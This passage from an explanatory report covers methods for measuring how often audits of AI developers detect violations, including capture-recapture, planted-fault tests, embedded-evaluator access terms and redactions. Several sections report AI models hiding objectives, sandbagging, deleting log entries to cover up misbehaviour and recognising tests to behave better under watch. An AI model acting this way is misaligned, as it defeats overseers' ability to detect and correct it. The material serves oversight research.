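AI developers also came under more scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents that companies disclosed in 2026. But OpenAI attracted suspicion because of what its own agents did, whereas Andersen's clients attracted it because of their auditor's work for another client, so a researcher can't assume that OpenAI's earlier violation rate matched other developers'. A closer parallel to the Andersen case would be an AI auditing firm with several clients losing its reputation over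 its work for one of them.

Even then, there would be too few companies for a precise estimate. Suppose new auditors found old violations at three of the discredited firm's four clients, while people found them at two of eight other developers. The estimated detection rate would be 25% divided by 75%, or one third, as in the Andersen study. But the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would run from 9% to above 100%, so it would exclude only detection rates below 9%.

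A developer or regulator could choose a random sample of last year's deployments and have a much more thorough team re-examine them. Researchers used similar back-checks on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. If the thorough team found 24 violations and the original reviewers had recorded only 8 of them, the original reviewers would have detected about a third of all violations, or less if they were even more likely to miss the violations that the thorough team also missed. This could work within a single company, as long as the company had kept its logs and hadn't known which deployments the team would choose.

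### Measuring the overlap between two searches

Biologists estimate how many animals they can't see by catching, tagging and releasing some, then later catching a second group. If many of the second group have tags, the first catch must have included a large share of the population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes this method, called capture-recapture, and notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

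Suppose two auditors search the same developer's records separately. One finds 20 violations, the other finds 15, and 6 violations are on both lists. The first auditor therefore found 6 of the second auditor's 15, or 40%. If that auditor also found 40% of all violations, the total must be 20/0.4 = 50. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂ = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

where N is the total number of violations, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each auditor found, and n₁₂ is the number they both found. The two lists contain 29 different violations, so about 21 remain undetected. The same figures imply a detection rate of 40% for the first auditor and 15/50, or 30%, for the second.

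A second inspector makes it possible to estimate undetected violations. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the number of defects and the detection rate can't both be estimated from one inspector's counts, for the same reason that Feinstein's method can't separate them without differences between examiners. With two inspectors, both quantities can be estimated from the overlap in what they find, provided that they work independently and every violation is equally easy to find.

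That second condition will often fail. Suppose a developer has 100 violations. Twenty are easy to find, such as missing signatures on required forms, and the other 80 are deep in the logs. The first auditor finds 16 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and the second finds 12 easy ones and 3 hard ones. Their totals are still 20 and 15, but because both found mostly easy violations, about 10 will be on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 violations. Together the auditors have found about 25, so they would conclude that they had found most of the violations when they had found about a quarter.

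An overlap of 6 doesn't rule out the problem either. If there were 50 violations that the auditors had a reasonable chance of finding and another 50 that neither could find, the two lists would look the same as in the original example. The estimate of 50 therefore covers only the violations that these methods can detect.

The estimated total can also be too high. If one auditor reads code while the other interviews staff, they may find different kinds of violation, so their lists overlap little. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two auditors are unlikely to make the same mistake. If 5 of the second auditor's 15 findings were wrong and none of those were on the first auditor's list, the correct estimate would be 20 × 10 / 6, or about 33, instead of 50.

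Auditors must be able to tell when they have found the same violation, which is difficult if confidentiality agreements stop them from sharing details. Gadrich and Katriel avoid this problem by using only the number of defects each inspector finds in each item. Both inspectors should find more defects in items that have more, so the detection rates can be estimated from how much the two counts rise and fall together. In simulations with an average of 10 defects per item and detection rates of 40% and 70%, the estimated number of defects per item averaged 10.5 with 100 items and 10.1 with 500.

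This version assumes that the underlying defect rate is the same for every item, which is a risky assumption for AI deployments. If half of a developer's teams averaged 2 violations per deployment and the other half averaged 18, the auditors' counts would rise and fall together mainly because some teams are more careless than others. Under the formula, counts that move together imply excellent detection, so it would give an estimate of about 1.4 violations per deployment when the true average is 10.

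Capture-recapture has an advantage in a small industry because it counts violations rather than companies. A single developer with a few dozen violations could provide enough data for an estimate, though a very rough one. In the original example, an overlap of 4 instead of 6 would raise the estimated total from 50 to 75, and an overlap of 8 would lower it to about 38.

The company's own staff could also be one of the two searchers. If an outside auditor found 15 violations and staff had already recorded 6 of them, the staff's detection rate would be about 40%, which would help estimate s₀, the detection rate without an audit. The auditor would have to search before reading the company's incident list, and the staff's records would have to date from before they knew an auditor was coming.

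### Planting faults

Researchers can also measure detection directly by creating violations themselves. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how employers of software security testers can insert vulnerabilities on purpose and see how many the testers find. It also warns that an estimate of the remaining vulnerabilities may be of little use if programmers are changing the code quickly. AI developers also change their systems quickly, so a measured detection rate may be out of date within months.

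The calculation is simple. If auditors find 6 of 10 seeded violations,

s = 6/10 = 60%

With so few planted faults, the 95% interval for the detection rate s runs from roughly 31% to 83%. Suppose the auditors also find genuine violations in 18% of deployments, not counting planted faults. The best estimate of the true rate is 18%/0.6 = 30%, but it could be anywhere from about 22% to 58%. Narrowing the interval for s to 10 percentage points either side would take around 90 planted faults.

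Estimating the effect of an audit takes more planted faults, because researchers also need to know the detection rate without an audit. In the earlier example, detection improved from 25% to 60%, a factor of 2.4, and the break-even factor was 1.8. Even if researchers knew the recorded rates exactly, they would need about 170 planted faults in each group for the 95% interval for the improvement to exclude 1.8. With only a handful of developers, each would have to accept dozens of planted faults.

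AI researchers have already tried planting faults in models. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. If the teams are treated as a random sample of auditors, this result is compatible with a detection rate from 30% to 95%. The exercise also tested only one planted fault, so it can't show how the same teams would have done with a different one.

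Anthropic built AI agents to audit models because people can't repeat a test once they know the answer, and recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible, according to its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. In a test where the auditor must find a model's hidden objective, a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. A different agent, designed to search for many kinds of bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 that researchers had planted, but a person then had to read many suspicious conversations. Anthropic cautions that the results may overstate the agents' ability because it used the hidden-objective test while developing them.

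AuditBench is a larger test of the same kind. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model and then made 10 guesses at the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat tools, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. With the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, the figure was 58.0%.

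How the researchers had planted the behaviour made an even bigger difference. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that displayed it, and they used a weaker and a stronger kind of training in concealment. Averaged across the auditing tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination and 22.2% with the hardest, although both covered the same 14 behaviours. Dividing a recorded rate of 18% by those two figures would give estimated true rates of 35% and 81%.

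Auditors can fail to find a planted fault when the people who planted it try hard to hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of auditors examined five models, some of which researchers had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and could not reliably tell those models from the harmless ones.

Anthropic warns that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because they trained each model narrowly to show one behaviour. Such training leaves readable traces in a small part of the model, whereas a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training could be spread more widely. If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, the estimated detection rate is too high and the estimated number of violations too low. If they are harder to find, as they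 might be when a skilled team has tried to hide them, the errors are reversed.

Auditors in these games also know there is something to find. The AuditBench agent was told to identify a planted behaviour, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. An auditor at a real company may be looking at a system with nothing wrong with it, and each false accusation does harm. A more realistic test would include models with no planted fault, not tell auditors which ones they were, and count false alarms as well as successes.

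The larger gap is that all of these exercises planted faults in models, and none measured how often an auditor notices that a developer skipped an evaluation or left a deployment unmonitored. A senior manager could plant such faults, for instance by adding a fictitious unmonitored deployment to the records an auditor will see. But the fiction has to be convincing, only a few people can know about it, and somebody has to make sure that it doesn't create a real danger or end up in a regulator's statistics.

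The most realistic seeded violations might be copies of real ones. If a developer learned from an outside victim that its monitoring had missed a violation, it could recreate the records as they stood before anyone knew and give them to an auditor who hadn't heard about the incident. But because somebody eventually noticed these violations, they may be easier to find than those that nobody has noticed.

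## What can an evaluator learn when the developer controls the data?

Comparing auditors, measuring the overlap between two searches, and planting faults all require the developer's records. Unless a law forces the developer to open these records, it chooses which ones an outside evaluator sees and how much of the result the public can read. Both choices affect which estimates are possible and how far to trust them.

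### What each level of access adds

To estimate an audit's effect, V₁ − V₀, researchers need to know the number of runs at risk, meaning the number of times a violation could have happened, because ten violations in 20 deployments is a far worse record than ten in 2,000. They also need incident logs, records from before the audit, and similar records from unaudited developers. To credit the audit with repairs, they need proof that the developer made them. The table shows what an evaluator could get at four levels of access if the developer provided the agreed access.

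| Access | Runs at risk | Incident logs | Period before the audit | Unaudited developers | Proof of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Only the evaluator's own tests | None | Old test results, if somebody kept them | Yes, for their public products | The old attack fails |
| Contracted model access | Only the evaluator's own tests | Usually none | Older versions, if the contract covers them | Only those that sign a contract | The old attack and variants of it fail |
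| Scoped internal access | The developer's own figure | Those the developer hands over | Documents the developer hands over | No | The developer's account of the repair |
| Embedded evaluator | A count from internal systems | Direct access | As far back as the records go | No | Inspection and retesting |

Anyone can test a public product, so an evaluator can send the same requests to the products of audited and unaudited developers, and knows exactly how many were sent. Evaluators with deeper access usually can't make this comparison, because only developers that agreed to an assessment provide the data. However, public testing reveals nothing about internal deployments, and it can't easily confirm a repair. If a harmful request stops working, the developer may have fixed the cause or only blocked that wording.

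Under contracted access, a developer lets chosen testers examine a model before release or with some safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one case. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The team found two weaknesses that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. From this result, an evaluator can learn how well one attack worked in CAISI's tests, but not how often real attackers tried something similar or whether OpenAI had followed its own rules when it built the product.

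Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was working to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument about timing is still sound, because a test just before release can't prevent an accident inside the company months earlier.

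If a developer shares checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, evaluators can test earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research thinks scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, may be easier to detect in these copies than in the final model, though it says it is very uncertain. Checkpoints can also help in estimating an audit's effect, because an evaluator who arrives in October can still test a model saved in June, before the audit began. The evaluator can't test the company's own conduct in June this way, and must rely on old records for evidence of skipped evaluations and unmonitored deployments.

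Scoped internal access lets an evaluator see some of those records. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such evidence can reveal a violation that no test of the model would show. But if an employee says there were "about 400" deployments, the evaluator is relying on the company's figure without having counted them independently.

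An embedded evaluator could count violations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk directly to staff. Such evaluators could randomly sample deployments, read logs from before they arrived, and check a repair themselves. They could then estimate V₁, and perhaps the same company's earlier violation rate, but they would still have no data from an unaudited developer.

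Measures to protect trade secrets can make comparisons even harder. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If different people examined each company, a difference in recorded violations could come from the evaluators, as it did with Feinstein's tax examiners.

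### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with deep access can still reach an unreliable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence their findings deserve. AAL-1, the lowest, reflects the best existing practice as of January 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation.

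At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditors make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. They can rule out company deception large enough to change their conclusion only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI developers in general should begin with AAL-1 and the leading ones should soon aim for AAL-2. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and need further research.

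Below AAL-4, any estimate of V₁ from audit data depends on the assumption that the company did not seriously deceive the auditor, and a researcher cannot test that assumption with more data from the same audit. The estimate will also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

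### What Anthropic agreed with METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people cited in the Indian Express report said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

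Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the embedded team's work.

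Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories the two agreed on beforehand. METR may then publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

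METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. Readers told that "outside evaluators" have examined Anthropic need to know the evaluators' tier, because a favourable report means less if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

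### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November divide the work among Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will set its own priorities within the selected training run. It can test checkpoints, read the monitoring records and examine rollouts, which are records of the model's attempts at its tasks.

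Those terms could support an estimate for that one run. Suppose METR read 1,000 randomly chosen rollouts and found misbehaviour in 12. The recorded rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 2.1%. If METR had measured its detection rate, it could divide the recorded rate by it to account for missed cases. The result would not apply to OpenAI's other training runs. Estimating what difference METR had made would also require a comparable run that nobody audited.

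Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control, or those of later models. They will assess the four claims that *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) says every developer must be able to make with confidence: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have never attempted it in internal use, and people would detect the reasoning behind it.

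The claim that models have never attempted subversion in internal use is especially hard to establish. If Apollo checked 3,000 random sessions out of a million and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 1,000 sessions. If the checks caught only half of all attempts, the number could be about 2,000. The claim about detecting a model's reasoning concerns s, the share of attempts that checks catch, so Apollo's other results will be easier to interpret if Apollo can measure s well.

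UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can refuse to share information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. If it does, Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

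A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can publish information from its conversations with them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against rumour and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence most likely to expose a violation that left no written record.

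Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The assessment may well make OpenAI's models safer but give outsiders little they can measure.

### The dispute over employee-like access

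In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short of it. In an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody had forced it to, but he too concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment.

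OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

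The disagreement matters for estimating s₁. An employee who knows about an unmonitored deployment may mention it to a colleague but is much less likely to ask for permission to tell an assessor. If the approved list is mainly people who run well-managed projects, interviews will miss violations even when everyone answers honestly.

OpenAI has also fired three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". NPR's report includes OpenAI's defence of the assessment programme but not its reasons for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish that the three were fired for their views on evaluators. Even so, colleagues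 who suspect a connection may become more careful about what they tell an assessor, which would lower s₁.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic will directly pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that such money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has commercial reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

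Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A donor-funded evaluator doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still can't do its work if the developer withdraws access. The experts whom Reuters consulted were also worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

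Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Ties between audit and industry can be close. For example, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

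Funding affects an estimate mainly through the detection rate. Suppose two developers each have violations in 30% of deployments. The first developer's auditor is willing to risk offending it, finds 60% of the violations, and records a rate of 18%. The second developer's auditor hopes to have its contract renewed, finds 40%, and records 12%. A researcher who assumed equal detection would wrongly rank the second developer as safer. To test whether funding affects detection, researchers could give a donor-funded and a company-funded auditor random samples of the same deployments, though a difference in results might also reflect skill.

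### Redactions as missing data

A redacted finding is a missing observation, and how much it biases the estimated violation rate depends on why it was redacted. Suppose an embedded evaluator reviews 100 deployments and finds violations in 30. The developer redacts 20 results because they would identify customers. If violations are equally common in the redacted and unredacted deployments, about 6 of the redacted results will be violations. The public will then see about 24 violations in 80 deployments, which is still about 30%.

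If the developer could veto any finding, it might instead block 20 of the 30 violations and none of the clean results. The public would then see 10 violations in 80 deployments, or 12.5%. In general, if the developer allows a share a of the violations and a share b of the clean results to appear, and r is the rate the evaluator recorded,

published rate = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

With r = 30%, a = 1/3 and b = 1, this gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%. If a full record from the year before the evaluator arrived showed the same 30%, someone comparing the two years would credit the audit with a fall of 17.5 percentage points, even though nothing had changed.

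An evaluator who can publish the number of withheld results can avoid much of the damage. Readers who knew that 20 of the 100 results were missing could work out that the recorded rate was between 10%, if all 20 were clean, and 30%, if all 20 were violations. If the evaluator could also say that all 20 were violations, without describing them, readers would know that the rate was exactly 30%. Knowing only the legal ground for each redaction, such as trade secrecy, helps less because the same ground can apply to both good and bad results.

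METR might be able to publish figures of this kind under its right to describe Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo under its right to explain OpenAI's. Apollo could report, for example, that OpenAI had declined to confirm 3 of the 12 employee statements it was asked about. By contrast, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions in a pilot at OpenAI that summer.

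The same arithmetic applies to whole reports. Suppose ten evaluators need the developer's permission to publish, and four of them reach unfavourable conclusions. If the developer blocks three of those four reports, the public will read seven reports, only one of them unfavourable. Readers can tell that reports are missing if the developer announces every assessment before it begins. Anthropic has announced SecureBio's review, so people would notice if no report appeared.

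An evaluator who sees the unredacted version of a document can judge whether its redactions are fair. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) saw the unredacted sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. These reviews give readers an independent opinion of the redactions, but not the data needed to check it.

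A count of redactions can also be zero when a report omits a great deal of evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a February 2026 Anthropic report that contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the evidence itself. A publication rule therefore needs to cover evidence the developer omits from a report as well as passages it redacts.

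### Estimating without disclosing

Developers have secrets to protect, and evaluators need to keep their test questions private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Several methods would let a researcher calculate a violation rate while the underlying records stay with the developer.

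The developer can run the evaluator's code on its own servers. For example, the evaluator might write a program that counts the deployment logs with no active monitor, and would receive only the totals. Apollo Research describes a similar idea in which evaluators run programs on a model's internals without being able to copy them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the threats to such remote evaluations and the safeguards that would protect both the evaluator and the developer's data. The evaluator still needs to know that the server ran the right program on the right data. Some chips can produce a signed statement of which program they ran, but the signature doesn't prove that the developer supplied genuine logs.

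In a secure data room, evaluators read original records on the developer's premises and take away only notes that both sides have agreed on. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Evaluators can use judgement and notice a suspicious gap that a counting program wouldn't detect. But they can't tell what the developer left out of the room, and other researchers can't repeat their work.

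A developer can also make its logs tamper-evident. It passes each day's log through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. The developer publishes the code every evening and includes it in the next day's log, which chains the days together. An evaluator who later receives the logs can recalculate the codes and detect any alteration.

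Publishing the codes reveals nothing useful about a log's contents, so developers could start before agreeing to any audit. If a developer began in January 2027 and invited auditors in 2029, researchers would have two years of earlier records that nobody could have changed without detection. But the check would not catch an entry that was false when it was first written.

Where even exact totals are sensitive, the developer can release noisy counts. A common method, differential privacy, adds a random number to each total, which limits what anyone can infer about whether a particular record was included. Suppose 18 of 100 deployments had violations and the noise comes from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with a scale of 2. The published figure will fall between 12 and 24 about 95% of the time. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published figure by a factor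 of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

This much noise would make a small study unreliable. If the previous year's exact count had been 10 and the developer had added noise to that count too, the apparent rise could be anywhere from about 0 to 16, instead of the true 8. With 1,000 deployments a year, the same noise would shift the estimated rate by only a tenth as much. Each additional count reveals a little more information, so the developer and the evaluator also have to agree on how many counts the evaluator can request.

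### Whether the logs are complete

None of these methods can prove that the developer recorded everything. A program counts only the deployments in the log, a hash protects only the entries that someone recorded, and adding noise to a total doesn't account for missing records.

Suppose a developer's log lists 900 deployments, 90 of them with violations, for a rate of 10%. If another 100 deployments were never logged, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, even if the evaluator found every violation in the log. Staff have a reason to leave out deployments that break the rules, so the true rate is more likely to be near the top of that range than if deployments were left out at random.

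An evaluator can look for gaps in the log by comparing it with a record that is harder to falsify, such as hardware use. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the information auditors should see. If the hardware was busy for 10,000 hours and the logged deployments account for only 9,000, the developer needs to explain the other 1,000. The evaluator can't infer the number of missing deployments from the missing hours, because one long run can use as much hardware as hundreds of short ones. The check also fails if the developer rents computers that the evaluator doesn't know about.

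Another check is to start some deployments without warning and see whether they appear in the log. If 20 out of 20 appear, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the logging system misses less than about 14% of deployments of that kind. This would catch careless logging, but not a manager who deliberately ran something outside the system.

Models may also interfere with the records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems. An agent that can delete its own log entries could leave a gap that neither the evaluator nor the developer knows about. Sending each entry immediately to a separate computer that the agent can't reach would make deletion harder, but the log would still miss anything the agent did before the first entry or through an unrecorded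 channel.

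## Does behaviour during an audit match behaviour outside it?

Even complete and accurate logs can be misleading if they cover only the weeks of the audit. People often take more care when they know somebody is watching, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. The auditor therefore measures the violation rate under observation, and violations may then increase after the auditor leaves.

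### The watched and unwatched rates

An audited developer can have one true violation rate while auditors watch and another while they don't. The gap is

g = V₁(unwatched) − V₁(watched)

If auditors watch a share w of the year's deployments, the rate for the whole year is

V₁ = V₁(watched) + (1 − w)g

Suppose a developer would leave 40% of its deployments unmonitored without an audit. Auditors come for three months, see a quarter of the year's deployments, and find every lapse. The developer leaves 20% unmonitored while they are there and 35% after they go. With this 15-point gap, the rate for the year is 20 + 0.75 × 15 = 31.25%. An analyst who compared 40% with the auditors' 20% would report a fall of 20 points, but the audit lowered the rate by 8.75 points over the whole year and by 5 points in the months without auditors.

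To measure g, a researcher needs information about the unwatched period. It should come from someone other than the auditors, because auditors can report false readings. In Gujarat, their false readings bunched just under the legal limit.

### Air pollution, hospitals and diesel cars

Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. The satellite data provide estimates of particle pollution, based on how much sunlight the particles block, whether or not a ground monitor is running. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

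Little else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is probably what causes the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day. Around sites that eventually closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure. Pollution then rose on days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been making brief cuts rather than moving their pollution to unmonitored days.

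The gap was much larger than average when more was at stake. It exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when the air had been far cleaner than the limit required. Local governments probably contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day, and such warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy. An AI developer may likewise change its behaviour most when an audit could delay a valuable release, so a gap measured at another time may understate that change.

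The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys*, compared patients admitted during the inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, records admissions all year, so they also had data for the weeks without an inspection. Their data covered 1,984 hospitals and about 1.7 million admissions.

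Of the patients who arrived during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.22. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 percentage points. The overall interval only just excludes zero, but when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the reduction in mortality for the actual dates was larger than 99.5% of those for the shuffled dates.

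Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the gain faded soon after the inspectors left. Rates of hospital-acquired infection, which inspectors do pay attention to, did not change. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more vigilant, though they could not establish the cause. An auditor who looked only at infections would have missed the gain.

Some Volkswagen diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies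 both as Volkswagens. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in about 590,000 of the company's vehicles detected an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test.

The road tests showed that emissions were higher than in the laboratory but not why, and some difference is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said he would not be surprised if road emissions over a trip were three to four times laboratory emissions (WVU Today, *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges*, 2017). On a drive of nearly 4,000 km, the second Volkswagen averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, about 16 times its laboratory result. If ordinary conditions explained a factor of four, the software would account for the remaining factor of four. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold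 on hills. A researcher who finds that an AI model behaves worse in use than in a test also has to ask what caused the difference, because real tasks may just be harder.

### Companies and models can both react

A developer usually knows when outsiders will test its model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although the standard it follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. With such short windows, w is close to zero, so the error includes almost the whole gap.

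The model can also react to an audit if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, mainly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Signs of it have become more common. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting invented data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra notes more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Chinese models went from almost no measured awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

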